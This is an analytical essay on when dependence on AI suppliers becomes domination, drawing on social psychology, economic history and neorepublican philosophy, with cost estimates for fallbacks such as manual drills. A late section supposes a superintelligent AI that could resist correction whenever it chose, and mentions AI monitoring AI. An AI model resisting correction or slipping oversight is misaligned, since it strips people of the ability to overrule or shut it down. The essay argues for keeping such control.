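#### Help that builds ability and help that keeps people dependent

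*Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (Nadler, 2002) extended these ideas from individuals to groups. Autonomy-oriented help gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, as when a supplier teaches an agency's staff to run and test an open-weight model. Dependency-oriented help gives them the full solution, as when a supplier takes in claims and sends back decisions.

Nadler predicted that a lower-status group would accept full solutions if it saw the inequality as legitimate and stable, but would avoid them if it thought the inequality was unfair and could change. A higher-status group might prefer to give full solutions because doing so preserves its advantage. AI suppliers also have a simpler motive, since an agency that can't do the work itself has to pay them again next year. The agency may also prefer the full solution because it is cheaper.

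Two experiments in Israel gave the theory some early support. In one, an experimenter introduced himself as either Arab or Jewish to 164 Arab pupils taking a difficult test, then gave some of them answers they had not asked for. Among pupils told he was Jewish, those who received answers rated their self-worth at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.0 for those who did not. Among pupils told he was Arab, the averages were 5.7 and 5.5. In the other experiment, 96 women students could ask for help. Arab students asked for less than half as much help from a Jewish experimenter as from an Arab one. Jewish students asked for similar amounts from both, although Nadler had expected them to avoid help from Arabs, the lower-status group. Neither experiment measured whether participants thought the inequality was unfair or likely to change.

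Nadler and Halabi tested this more directly in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*. They told 67 students that they belonged to a group with weaker thinking abilities. Some students heard that people's results stayed the same from test to test, and others heard that results might change. Some then received a note from a supposed member of the stronger group with the answers to four anagrams. Students reacted badly to this help when they thought the ranking could change. In a later experiment with competing high schools, pupils asked the higher-status school for the least help when they identified strongly with their own school, the ranking seemed changeable, and the help came as full solutions.

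A ministry buying software is very different from a student solving anagrams, but if the pattern holds more widely, people may resent their dependence more when they begin to hope it will end. A country that is trying to build its own AI might resent its American suppliers more than a country that has given up, even if their contracts are identical. For the same reason, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an arrangement is fair.

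### When mutual need keeps the peace

Economists have measured how majorities treated minorities whose services they needed. These studies show when people turned on others they depended on, but they are a poor guide to how AI companies behave or what those companies deserve. In the two studies about Jews, the attackers falsely blamed vulnerable people who did not rule them. Today's largest AI companies, by contrast, can lobby governments and withdraw a service from a whole country.

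Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied Hindu-Muslim riots in South Asia. From about the eighth to the seventeenth century, the pilgrimage to Mecca gave Muslims trading contacts across the Indian Ocean. Hindus in port towns wanted the trade but could neither copy those contacts nor seize them. Any Muslim could enter the trade, so traders competed and local people got better prices. Jha argues that peace lasts when one group provides a service that others can't copy or take by force, and when both groups share the gains.

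Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the former medieval ports and roughly 40% of other towns had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot. After allowing for geography and history, Jha estimated that a medieval port was about 25 percentage points less likely to have a riot and had about one-fifth as many riots. Muslims had long since lost their dominance of the trade, but Jha credits customs and organisations that outlived that dominance, such as those of the Bohras, a Muslim trading community in Surat that pays for clinics open to everyone. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins, and where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the rulers' favour, were almost twice as prone to riots as other towns.

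The contrast between 10% and 40% probably overstates the effect of trade, because ports differ from inland towns in many ways. Of the 53 towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports, nine (17%) had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports (10%). This gap is much smaller, although Jha still found a large effect after using the natural harbours to correct for how traders had chosen their ports. *Unfinished Business* (Jha, 2013) also found that close election results predicted more riots in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2002, but less so in medieval ports.

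Frontier AI partly meets the condition that others can't copy or seize the service. Few countries can build such a model, and a government that seized a data centre wouldn't gain the engineers who improve the software. It is less certain that suppliers will keep sharing the gains. In Jha's theory, a small group with few competitors can charge so much that others are tempted to take its profits by force, even if this ends the trade. Competition between AI suppliers has cut prices sharply since 2024, so customers have received much of the gain. If the market shrank to two suppliers and they raised their prices, institutions would need AI as much as ever but have more reason to resent its owners.

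### When the need ends or the future becomes uncertain

*Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2018) examines what happened when a majority began to provide a service for itself. The medieval Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest, and moneylending became the main occupation of Jews in Germany. After the Reformation began in 1517, looser rules let Protestants compete with Jewish lenders.

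Becker and Pascali compared 1,298 German cities over four centuries, counting both killings and expulsions of Jews as pogroms. On average, a city had a pogrom in 13% of the centuries studied. After the Reformation, the probability of a pogrom rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, and this shift appeared only in cities where Jews had been moneylenders.

In trading cities with Jewish lenders, the probability of a pogrom rose from about 30% to 40% if the city became Protestant and fell from about 40% to 10% if it stayed Catholic, so much of the relative rise in Protestant cities came from the fall in Catholic ones. Religious hatred could also explain some of the difference, because Martin Luther called for the expulsion of Jews. But the shift was stronger in areas with Calvinist rulers, and Calvin was less hostile to Jews and more accepting of interest.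 Becker and Pascali had no direct measure of competition in lending just after the Reformation, so their explanation that such competition drove the shift fits the evidence but is not certain.

The Jewish lenders' position was more like that of workers replaced by AI than that of AI companies, because the lenders lost some of their protection when others no longer needed their service.

In the Russian Empire, violence against Jews broke out even while people still needed the services they provided. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) covers pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the empire confined most of its Jews. Russian law barred Jews from farming in most of the Pale, and many became traders or moneylenders.

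In an average year, a given locality had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. During political turmoil, such as a revolution or the aftermath of a tsar's assassination, a local crop failure raised the probability by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8. In politically calm times, neither had this effect. Even the famine of 1891, the empire's worst in the period, did not cause a wave of pogroms.

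Pogroms were much more likely where Jews dominated the trades that served farming. When turmoil, a crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the estimated probability of a pogrom was 12.5% where every moneylender and grain trader was Jewish, and zero where no moneylenders and few grain traders were. Jewish dominance of other trades did not have this effect, which is hard to explain if people were simply blaming Jews for every misfortune.

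Grosfeld and colleagues think debt is the explanation. In a normal bad year, lenders let peasants pay later because they expected to do business with them again. During turmoil, nobody knew whether the peasants would still have land or be free to trade the following year, so lenders demanded immediate repayment from people who couldn't pay. Grosfeld and colleagues infer this mainly from where and when the pogroms happened. Their explanation doesn't mean that the lenders were at fault or that antisemitism was unimportant. Many attackers justified themselves with the false story that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. Most Jews in the Pale were poor, and the state taxed them twice over.

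For AI, this finding is most useful for understanding how patient a supplier will be in a crisis. Suppose a banking collapse leaves a hospital unable to pay its AI supplier for a month. A supplier that expects to keep the hospital as a customer can wait for the money. But one that fears the government will soon nationalise its data centres may demand payment immediately or switch off the service, just when patients need the hospital most. A supplier that has kept its customers content for years could therefore make them furious within a week.

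### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Much of the public evidence about resentment of AI comes from the United States. Wooldridge and Holmes cite these figures:

| Evidence | Result | Closest grievance |
|---|---|---|
| A poll on jobs, cited by Wooldridge | 40% of Americans fear losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier | Losing income |
| A poll on AI, cited by Wooldridge | 66% of voters fear AI | Could be any of them |
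| Gallup, March 2026, cited by Holmes | 71% oppose a data centre in their area, 48% strongly | Mainly local costs, perhaps also ownership |
| Data-centre projects, cited by Wooldridge | Local people blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025 | Mainly local costs, perhaps also ownership |

The poll on jobs is the easiest to interpret, but it measures fear rather than lost income, and "technology" includes more than AI.

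Opposition to data centres is harder to interpret. Holmes links it to higher electricity bills, threatened water supplies and the small number of permanent jobs. Someone could object to all of these and still use a chatbot every day. People also often oppose airports and waste plants near their homes, so we could learn more about attitudes to AI from Gallup's 71% if Gallup had asked the same people about a large warehouse that used as much power. Local ballots on data centres have the same weakness, because they don't distinguish voters worried about water from voters who object to the owners' wealth.

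None of these figures measures how many people resent being unable to refuse AI at a hospital or benefits office. Pollsters could separate the grievances by changing one detail at a time. They could ask opponents of a data centre whether they would accept it if the company paid the extra cost of their electricity, and then if the county owned half. People who changed their minds only at the second offer would care about more than their bills. Pollsters could also ask benefits claimants whether they would wait an extra month for a person to decide their claim.

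### Shared control or a harmful backlash

Resentment can lead people to use leverage they already have. AI companies need land, water, electricity and local permission. Holmes points out that communities can withhold that permission even if the companies no longer need local workers. He argues that people could use this leverage to demand a new bargain, including taxes on automated wealth and democratic control of the infrastructure AI runs on.

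Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a county. The county could agree on condition that the company pays for new power lines, reserves 2% of the centre's computing capacity for local hospitals in an emergency, and lets a public board veto any decision to cut the hospitals off. If the site is worth £50 million more to the company than the next best one, the county can demand conditions that cost the company almost that much. If a neighbouring county has an equally good site and asks for nothing, the first county can demand very little unless the two counties agree on common terms. Conditions like these would give people some control over AI, but they wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

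American farmers won something similar from the railways in the nineteenth century. Many had only one line to their markets, and its owners could charge almost whatever they liked. The farmers' anger helped bring about the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required reasonable rates. Regulators didn't gain the power to set maximum rates until 1906, so effective control took nearly 20 years, but the railways kept operating in the meantime.

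Communities have to bargain before the company builds, because afterwards it no longer needs their permission. Holmes also warns that a determined government could overrule them by taking the land through compulsory purchase, passing a national law that overrides local planning, or using emergency powers over the grid.

#### Attacks and bans

Some people have already turned to violence. Wooldridge describes two incidents in April 2026. A man in San Francisco was allegedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives' names and addresses. In Indianapolis, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada worries that extremists will choose less protected targets now that executives and data centres have guards. A technician or a clerk at a benefits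 office is much easier to reach than the head of an AI company. Mobs in the Pale also attacked people who were nearby but had no control over the harvest or the succession of the tsars.

Attacks can also hurt the people who depend on AI. If somebody destroyed the data centre used by the benefits agency in the earlier example, claims would pile up just as they would after a cut-off. A sudden legal ban on the system would have the same effect.

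A ban on new data centres is much milder because existing services continue. A county that is short of water may have good reason to refuse a data centre, and it can only bargain if the company believes the county might refuse. But if many places refuse, computing may stay scarce, and the companies that already own data centres will face fewer new rivals and be able to charge more. Bans supported by voters who are angry about concentrated ownership could therefore make ownership more concentrated.

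Owners can also respond by protecting themselves instead of sharing control. The British government sent as many as 14,000 troops against the Luddites, so factory owners had little need to settle with them. AI companies could build their own power stations, move to places where few people can object, and lobby for laws that overrule local governments. People would then have less to bargain with the next time they wanted something from these companies. For example, a company would no longer need a county's cooperation if it generated its own electricity on land that the national government had taken for it over the county's objections.

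## What separates reliance from domination

Neorepublican political philosophers judge dependence by asking what the stronger party could do to the weaker one, and whether anybody could stop it. They don't rely on how people feel about their dependence, which is a poor guide to whether anything is wrong with it. Hospital staff may resent a supplier that treats the hospital well, and agency officials who have learned to like bad terms won't complain about them.

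### The kindly slaveholder

The standard example of domination without interference is a kind slaveholder who leaves an enslaved person alone. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this person is still not free, so freedom must mean more than nobody interfering with you. The slaveholder could start interfering at any moment, so the enslaved person has to keep the slaveholder in a good mood.

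*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever it likes and without suffering for it. This holds even if it never interferes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Domination* (2018) explains that interference in Pettit's sense can remove an option, replace it with another or misrepresent it. An AI supplier could remove one of a benefits agency's options by cutting the agency off, replace one by doubling the price, or misrepresent one through a model that gives caseworkers a low rating for a strong claim.

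Some interference is harmless, as when a friend locks up the alcohol of someone who is trying to quit drinking and is grateful for the help. Pettit's rough check for domination is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The director of a benefits agency might fail it if they didn't dare criticise their AI supplier in public a week before the contract renewal.

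### Lovett's three conditions

The American political theorist Frank Lovett gave a more detailed account in 2010. As Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, explains, it applies to people or groups whose actions affect one another, and it requires three things:

1. *Dependence.* The weaker party would pay an unreasonably high price to leave, though leaving need not be impossible. A worker who could find an equally good job tomorrow has a low exit cost and probably isn't dependent enough for the employer to dominate them.
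2. *Unequal power.* The stronger party can interfere in the weaker one's choices more than the weaker one can interfere in return.
3. *Arbitrary power.* No effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about reliably constrain the stronger party.

Lovett's first two conditions, dependence and unequal power, also appear in Emerson's theory. Because of the third, two relationships can be equally lopsided while only one of them is domination.

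Pettit and Lovett disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the rulers, but everyone else can now plan their lives and no longer has to seek the rulers' goodwill, so Lovett thinks there is less domination. Pettit thinks power remains arbitrary unless the people subject to it have some control over it. Lovett's early view implied that even apartheid, though still oppressive, might have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, which many people would find hard to accept.

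An AI supplier could meet Lovett's criterion with a standard contract that it wrote itself, as long as courts enforced the contract. To meet Pettit's, it would also have to give its customers, and perhaps the people whose cases they decide, some influence over the terms.

#### Can equals dominate each other?

Lovett dropped the second condition in 2022 because of an argument by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. Schmidt imagines a Wild West town with no law, where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first kills. Everyone is at everyone else's mercy, and Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other even though nobody has more power than anyone else.

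MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, replies that nobody in this town is subordinate to anyone else or has an inferior status that would stop them looking others in the eye. If we call their situation domination, the word no longer identifies what is wrong with a kindly slaveholder or a benevolent despot. MacRae is probably right about the word. But whatever we call their situation, the townspeople have good reason to want a sheriff, and a defence ministry and an AI supplier that could each ruin the other have a similar reason to want a court.

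### Why self-restraint isn't enough

Lovett denies that a power-holder's self-restraint reduces domination at all. If a slaveholder promises never to use the whip, a beating may be less likely, but the slaveholder still decides whether it happens. Pettit similarly holds that only outside checks reduce domination, unless something inside the power-holder makes them unable to use their power, as a deep neurosis might.

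Suppose an AI supplier promises in a published policy to give customers 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model. If the supplier can rewrite the policy, an agency can rely only on the supplier's goodwill. If the promise is in a contract, and a court would make the supplier pay £50 million for breaking it, the agency has an outside check on the supplier.

Some critics think this makes character matter too little. The political theorist Melvin Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American writers, such as David Walker, to argue that limiting white Americans' power by law was not enough while they still regarded black people as inferior. Another critic, Corey Katz, thinks domination should refer to harm that people actually suffer, since it would be strange to speak of European domination if Columbus had sailed around the edge of the Americas and never landed.

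These critics show that a theory about the capacity to interfere can't fully explain the wrongs of contempt and actual harm, but not that goodwill can replace an outside check. An agency choosing between two suppliers should still prefer the one with the better record, because it is less likely to cause harm. But the agency would also be trusting whoever runs that company in ten years.

### Does the theory find domination everywhere?

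The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that Pettit's theory condemns people who care for others. A devoted carer could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it, and under his theory that capacity to interfere is enough for domination. Pettit accepts that without any law, loving parents would dominate their children just as uncaring ones would. Friedman would call only actual or attempted interference domination. Eva Kittay, who also writes about care, argues that unequal power becomes domination only if the carer abuses it.

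Defenders of the theory reply that they measure power by what someone can do without being punished. By this measure, a carer who would go to prison for hurting a patient has less power than one whom nobody would ever question. They also object that Friedman's version has the odd result that a husband doesn't dominate his wife if she avoids his temper, and so any interference, by constantly flattering him.

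The reply about punishment is convincing where somebody is watching. It is weaker for a patient who lives alone with a carer and can't speak, but there the worry about domination seems justified. By the same reasoning, a hospital can depend heavily on an AI supplier without the supplier dominating it, provided that someone would notice and punish abuse.

A broader version of the objection is that almost anyone can interfere with someone else. Strong people could overpower weak ones, and a stranger can take the last seat in a café. Keith Dowding adds that everyone always faces some group of people who could stop them from doing something. If all of this counts as domination, nobody can avoid it and there is little point in complaining about it.

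Lovett replies to Dowding that a group dominates only if its members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. Students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor, but they don't dominate the professor because none of them expects the others to join in. Diners in an expensive restaurant do dominate a homeless person who comes in to use the toilet, since they can expect the staff and other diners to help remove the person. By this standard, the three largest American cloud companies don't normally dominate a foreign agency as a group, because they compete, but a US government order could make them act together within a day.

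Christopher McCammon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of domination, would deal with the café seat by counting as domination only power that can make refusal so damaging that the other side gives in, whatever its reasons for refusing. A company may be free to withdraw an agency's spell-checker at any time, but it couldn't obtain much by threatening to do so, whereas the company behind the agency's claims system could. This makes domination a matter of degree, which is less tidy than a yes-or-no test but fits the range of things institutions buy.

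### Domination without a master

In the nineteenth century, American labour reformers complained that workers could leave any particular boss but couldn't do without one, because other people owned the land and tools. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue from cases like this that social structures can dominate people even if no individual does.

For Gädeke, domination comes from rules and customs that give some people a lower standing. Gädeke gives the example of a man who has just escaped from slavery and mugs an elderly slaveholder. At that moment he can interfere with the slaveholder at will, but it would be perverse to say that he is the one who dominates, because the law treats him as property and will send people to hunt him down. Hasan goes further and says that individuals as such never dominate.

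Pettit and Lovett reply that unjust structures enable particular people to dominate others. Slave law gives slaveholders their power, but the slaveholders are the ones who hold it. On this view, a complaint of domination is a complaint against somebody, which distinguishes domination from bad luck.

The disagreement matters for an agency that can choose among ten AI suppliers but can no longer work without AI. On Lovett's account, none of them dominates the agency if it can easily leave any of them. But suppose all ten insist on keeping customers' data for 30 days. The agency has to accept a rule it had no part in making, and switching suppliers won't help. Gädeke's approach explains why the agency might still have a complaint. Lovett's is more useful for deciding what to do about it, because someone has to change the rule, and the suppliers or the governments that regulate them could do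 so.

### Can an AI system dominate?

In Lovett's and Pettit's theories, only an agent can dominate, meaning something that acts intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Some warehouses use software to set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, and the workers usually have no way to contest its decisions. If the software has no aims of its own, the company that installed it dominates the workers through it.

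#### The case for automated rule

Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions could make people freer. Neorepublicans value the rule of law because it replaces the will of officials with rules. But officials still have to apply the rules, and vague rules leave them a lot of discretion. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over every passer-by, because courts often defer to the officer's judgement.

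Pettit accepts officials' discretion if people can contest decisions, officials face punishment for abuse, there is good reason to trust them, citizens have equal influence over the laws, and those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that these conditions are hard to meet, and that a person the police search is still subject to an officer's will. An automated system has no will and no moods, and nobody needs to flatter it. If it is transparent, people can also predict what it will decide.

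One objection is that an automated system merely carries out its designer's will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general decision made in advance is still better than a fresh one about each person. They also accept that automation needs democratic control. A bank's lending algorithm doesn't reduce domination if it serves only the bank's interests and customers can't contest the results. A public system could reduce domination if elected representatives authorised the system, people could appeal against its decisions, and it considered only factors that everyone could accept as relevant.

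Sparks and Jayaram are still uneasy about a machine that sends people to prison. People can criticise an algorithm, but it makes no sense to resent one, and its designers can say they didn't foresee the result. They suggest that people have a small but valuable kind of influence when they can blame an official who feels the blame.

#### Hamilton's opposing case

Hamilton argues that AI already dominates people, citing advertising and social media. Someone secretly shopping for an engagement ring may have to use a private browsing window so that targeted ads on other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with the shopper, but the shopper is already working around a system they can't hold to account. Companies can also use such systems to influence elections in countries where the companies are hard to regulate. Regulation is hard because they operate across borders and change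 their products faster than governments write rules.

Hamilton regards the two arguments as complementary because Sparks and Jayaram also say that unaccountable systems can leave people dominated, and this is largely right. The arguments differ mostly in their cases, since one is about public officials and the other about private platforms. It is harder to say where an official's discretion goes when an agency automates.

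Suppose the benefits agency once had 500 caseworkers who each decided 200 claims a week. A prejudiced caseworker could mistreat up to 200 claimants. Automation concentrates discretion in whoever controls the model, who can affect all 100,000. But an auditor can test one model far more easily than 500 people, by running the same claim through it with only the claimant's name or age changed. Automation therefore reduces domination only if somebody outside the agency and the supplier is allowed to inspect the model.

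The case for automated rule also fits some technologies much better than others. A speed camera applies a fixed limit, but a language model that weighs medical evidence makes the kind of judgement officials used to make. It may be more consistent than they were, but the supplier decides how it treats doubtful evidence and can change that with the next update.

Sparks and Jayaram's argument depends partly on the claim that automated systems have no will. In a footnote, they allow that people could sensibly blame a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to a will, but they set that possibility aside as remote from their concerns. An AI that pursued its own goals could itself dominate people if nobody could stop it. Determining whether a particular system has such goals requires evidence about its behaviour.

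### Four relationships compared

Lovett's conditions separate some relationships that look alike:

| Relationship | Cost of leaving | Balance of power | What limits the stronger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city and its regulated water company | Residents would have to move away | Very unequal | Price limits, quality standards and a ban on cutting off homes |
| A patient and a hospital | Low for a planned operation, perhaps fatal in an emergency | Very unequal | Consent, licensing and negligence law |
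| Workers in a company town | Losing job and home together | Very unequal | Very little |
| The benefits agency and its only AI supplier | 12 weeks of delay and a backlog of 960,000 claims | Unequal | The contract and general law |

People in the city can't do without water or choose another company, so they are more dependent than the agency is. But in England, for example, a regulator limits what water companies may charge, and since 1999 the law has forbidden them to disconnect a home over an unpaid bill. Such rules prevent domination only if somebody enforces them. Southern Water illegally dumped sewage between 2010 and 2015, but a court didn't impose a record £90 million fine on it until 2021.

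A patient may be unconscious and completely dependent on strangers, but has protections that come from outside the relationship. Doctors need a licence, generally can't treat a competent adult who refuses, and can be taken to court for negligence.

The philosopher Tom O'Shea points out that hospitals also have power because they can fail to help, and a theory built around interference can miss this. Similarly, a supplier that stops providing AI could say that it has merely stopped helping. That defence is weak if the agency has let its skilled staff go, because withdrawing the AI then leaves the agency unable to pay claimants, whether we call that interference or a failure to help.

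In Pullman, a company town near Chicago, a railway-carriage manufacturer was also its workers' landlord and could end their leases at ten days' notice. When orders fell in 1893, the company cut wages but not rents. Workers had no regulator to complain to, and leaving could mean losing their homes. They went on strike in 1894, and federal troops helped break the strike. This relationship met all three conditions, even in the years when the company treated its workers well.

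Whether the benefits agency is closer to the water company's customers or to the workers in Pullman depends largely on its contract. The supplier dominates the agency if it can raise the price each year, change the model without asking and end the service at a month's notice. The supplier's power is much less arbitrary if the contract fixes the price, requires the agency's consent to important changes and lets an independent arbitrator order the supplier to continue. But no contract with a supplier binds a foreign government. The US order of June 2026 took models away from foreign customers who had no say in it, so an agency abroad could be protected from its supplier and still be subject to the US government's arbitrary power.

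Claimants can't take their claims elsewhere, so they can be subject to the agency's arbitrary power even if the agency has excellent terms with its supplier.

### What makes dependence safe, and what can replace what

The four cases suggest that dependence is safer when the weaker party can realistically leave, the stronger party can't change the rules alone, there is a way to contest decisions, each side needs the other, and somebody can still check the work.

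*Affordable exit* and *binding rules* can often substitute for each other. Residents with a well-regulated water company don't need a second one, and an agency that can change suppliers in a week needs fewer rules. But exit helps only if the same power can't also control the alternative, so moving from one American supplier to another doesn't protect an agency from a US export order.

*A way to contest decisions* is needed as well as rules. An appeal panel with no standards to apply can only offer its own opinion, which moves the arbitrary power from the supplier to the panel. If nobody can invoke a standard, the stronger party decides whether it has met it. Relations between a water company and its customers are tolerable largely because there are both rules and a way to contest the company's decisions.

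*Mutual need* is the weakest protection. In Lovett's original theory, domination required unequal power, so mutual need could prevent it alone by making power equal. He later dropped that requirement, and mutual need is no longer enough by itself. It also does little to deter abuses the agency might never notice, and it disappears if the supplier finds enough new customers.

*The ability to check the work* is necessary for all the others but can't replace any of them. An agency that can't recognise bad decisions doesn't know when to leave, when the supplier has broken a rule or what to complain about. Someone else can do the checking for the dependent party. Few households could test their own water for lead, but they are safe because independent laboratories test it for them. Claimants could rely on outside examiners in the same way, as long as the examiners could judge a claim without using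 the model they were examining.

### The dispute of November 2026

Late in 2026, people who build AI argued in public about whether humanity should eventually let AI take charge. Critics call support for this "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) helped start the argument by describing a conversation with someone at a large AI company. This person didn't want people to live under a superintelligent AI, which they hoped would be benevolent, but thought the only alternative was everyone dying.

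Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will displace people as the driving force in society the "silent consensus". He told an audience at Harvard in October that people in the industry share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* and stated that the views were personal.

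A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

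Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if an autocrat could decide more efficiently, this wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. His argument resembles Pettit's about the kindly slaveholder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he didn't address his earlier remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

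Amodei distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI systems too autonomously, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

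The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful, but it breaks down in essential institutions. An AI that decides one disability claim is performing a task, but if it decides every claim in a country where nobody can overturn its decisions or replace it, it is governing disabled people. Under Lovett's and Pettit's theories, a better test would be who can reverse the AI's decisions in each use and how difficult that would be.

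The companies may differ less by this standard than their leaders' statements suggest. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most of them reject a handover but have no worked-out alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor and contain untrustworthy ones while people keep control. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

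#### What good values in an AI would settle

Suppose a developer builds a superintelligent AI that cares deeply about people and will always treat them well. This would settle the most urgent question, whether the AI will harm them. The same is true in Mohseni's model, where people's welfare depends on an AI's alignment once it neither needs nor fears them.

Good values in an AI wouldn't settle whether it dominates the people who depend on it. If nobody could overrule or replace it, they would be in the position of a slave with a kind master, protected only by the AI's self-restraint. *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it discusses a passage in which Amodei imagines AI systems giving out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. It likens the systems to parents who look after their human children and decide how to reward or punish them. Human parents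 at least answer to courts and relatives, and their authority ends when their children grow up.

Developers could train an AI to accept correction, and Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Such training makes correction more likely to work, but if the AI could resist whenever it chose, people would still be relying on its willingness to be corrected. They also need the means to enforce correction, such as control of the computers the AI runs on and a fallback that lets them switch it off without serious disruption.

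Pettit's exception for a power-holder disabled by something like a neurosis might offer another way to avoid domination, if training could make an AI incapable of choosing to harm people. But developers who can retrain the AI can remove that incapacity, which leaves people at the developers' mercy. Preventing anyone from retraining it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in its values.

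Someone could accept all of this and still favour a handover, since Pettit's theory explains what people would lose but doesn't prove that they should refuse an AI that could prevent millions of deaths. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect, because a slaveholder has no better judgement than the people he owns, while a superintelligent AI might have far better judgement than anyone. But superior judgement doesn't normally require unconditional power. For example, patients can refuse an operation even though they rely on surgeons who know much more than they do.

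## Measures that keep dependence in check, and what they cost

To prepare for losing its AI supplier, a benefits agency can have caseworkers practise deciding claims themselves and keep a second AI system in reserve. It pays for both even in years when nothing goes wrong. To a finance minister looking for savings, they will look wasteful, because software decides claims faster than the caseworkers and the reserve system decides none. Whether they are worth the money depends on how likely a cut-off is and whether they would work if one happened.

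### Working without the AI

A fallback helps no matter why the AI stopped. A caseworker who can decide a claim by hand can keep working whether the supplier raised its price, a government ordered the service shut down, or a data centre caught fire.

Employing caseworkers is expensive, though. Suppose each caseworker in the invented agency can decide 200 claims a week by hand and costs £90,000 a year, including managers, offices and training. The agency's AI does the work of 400 caseworkers for a fee of £26 million a year. Those caseworkers would cost £36 million, so the agency saves £10 million a year. Hiring back 200 of them would cost £18 million a year, which is more than the saving. A substitute AI system that could take over within a week might cost £3 million a year.

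If each week that a claim waits costs £100, as in the earlier calculation, we can work out how likely a 12-week cut-off has to be before each preparation pays for itself:

| Preparation | Yearly cost | Harm avoided in one cut-off | Pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 more caseworkers | £18 million | £288 million | 6.3% |
| Substitute ready in one week | £3 million | £572 million | 0.5% |

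If an agency has a working substitute, the extra caseworkers would save only £2 million per cut-off. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the substitute fails and the agency has to wait the full 12 weeks, they would save £59 million on average. The agency therefore needs to know how reliable the substitute is before deciding how many caseworkers to keep. A hospital might need the extra staff anyway, because its patients can't wait even a week.

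#### Timed switching tests

In a timed switching test, managers turn off the main system on a working day and measure how long the substitute takes to start deciding real claims. They also compare a sample of the substitute's decisions with those of experienced caseworkers. Then they switch back, which can also fail. An agency might begin with 1,000 claims overnight, move on to one region and eventually switch all claims without telling staff in advance.

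These tests can harm claimants. If the substitute gets 4% of claims wrong instead of 2%, a full-day test of 20,000 claims produces 400 extra wrong decisions, which caseworkers should find and correct before any letters go out. Tests can also be too easy. Engineers with a month's notice can fix problems that would have stopped them in a real emergency, and a test that leaves the cloud running won't reveal that both systems need it. The result would be more believable if an outside examiner picked the date and decided what to turn off.

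#### Manual drills

Manual drills maintain people's skills. The agency could have staff decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims a week without AI, which would occupy ten caseworkers and cost £900,000 a year. If its 100 remaining caseworkers took turns, each would spend one week in ten on manual work. Auditors could also compare these decisions with the AI's. The agency would have to block access to AI during the drill, because some people will use it even when told not to, as programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies.

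There is little evidence yet on how well such drills prepare an institution to lose its AI, and the closest cases involve ordinary computers. In March 2019, ransomware locked the systems of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Some of its plants kept running by hand, and retired employees who remembered the paper procedures came back to help. The company was lucky to have computerized recently enough that such people were still around. Even so, the attack cost it roughly $70 million in the first half of the year.

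#### Paying early

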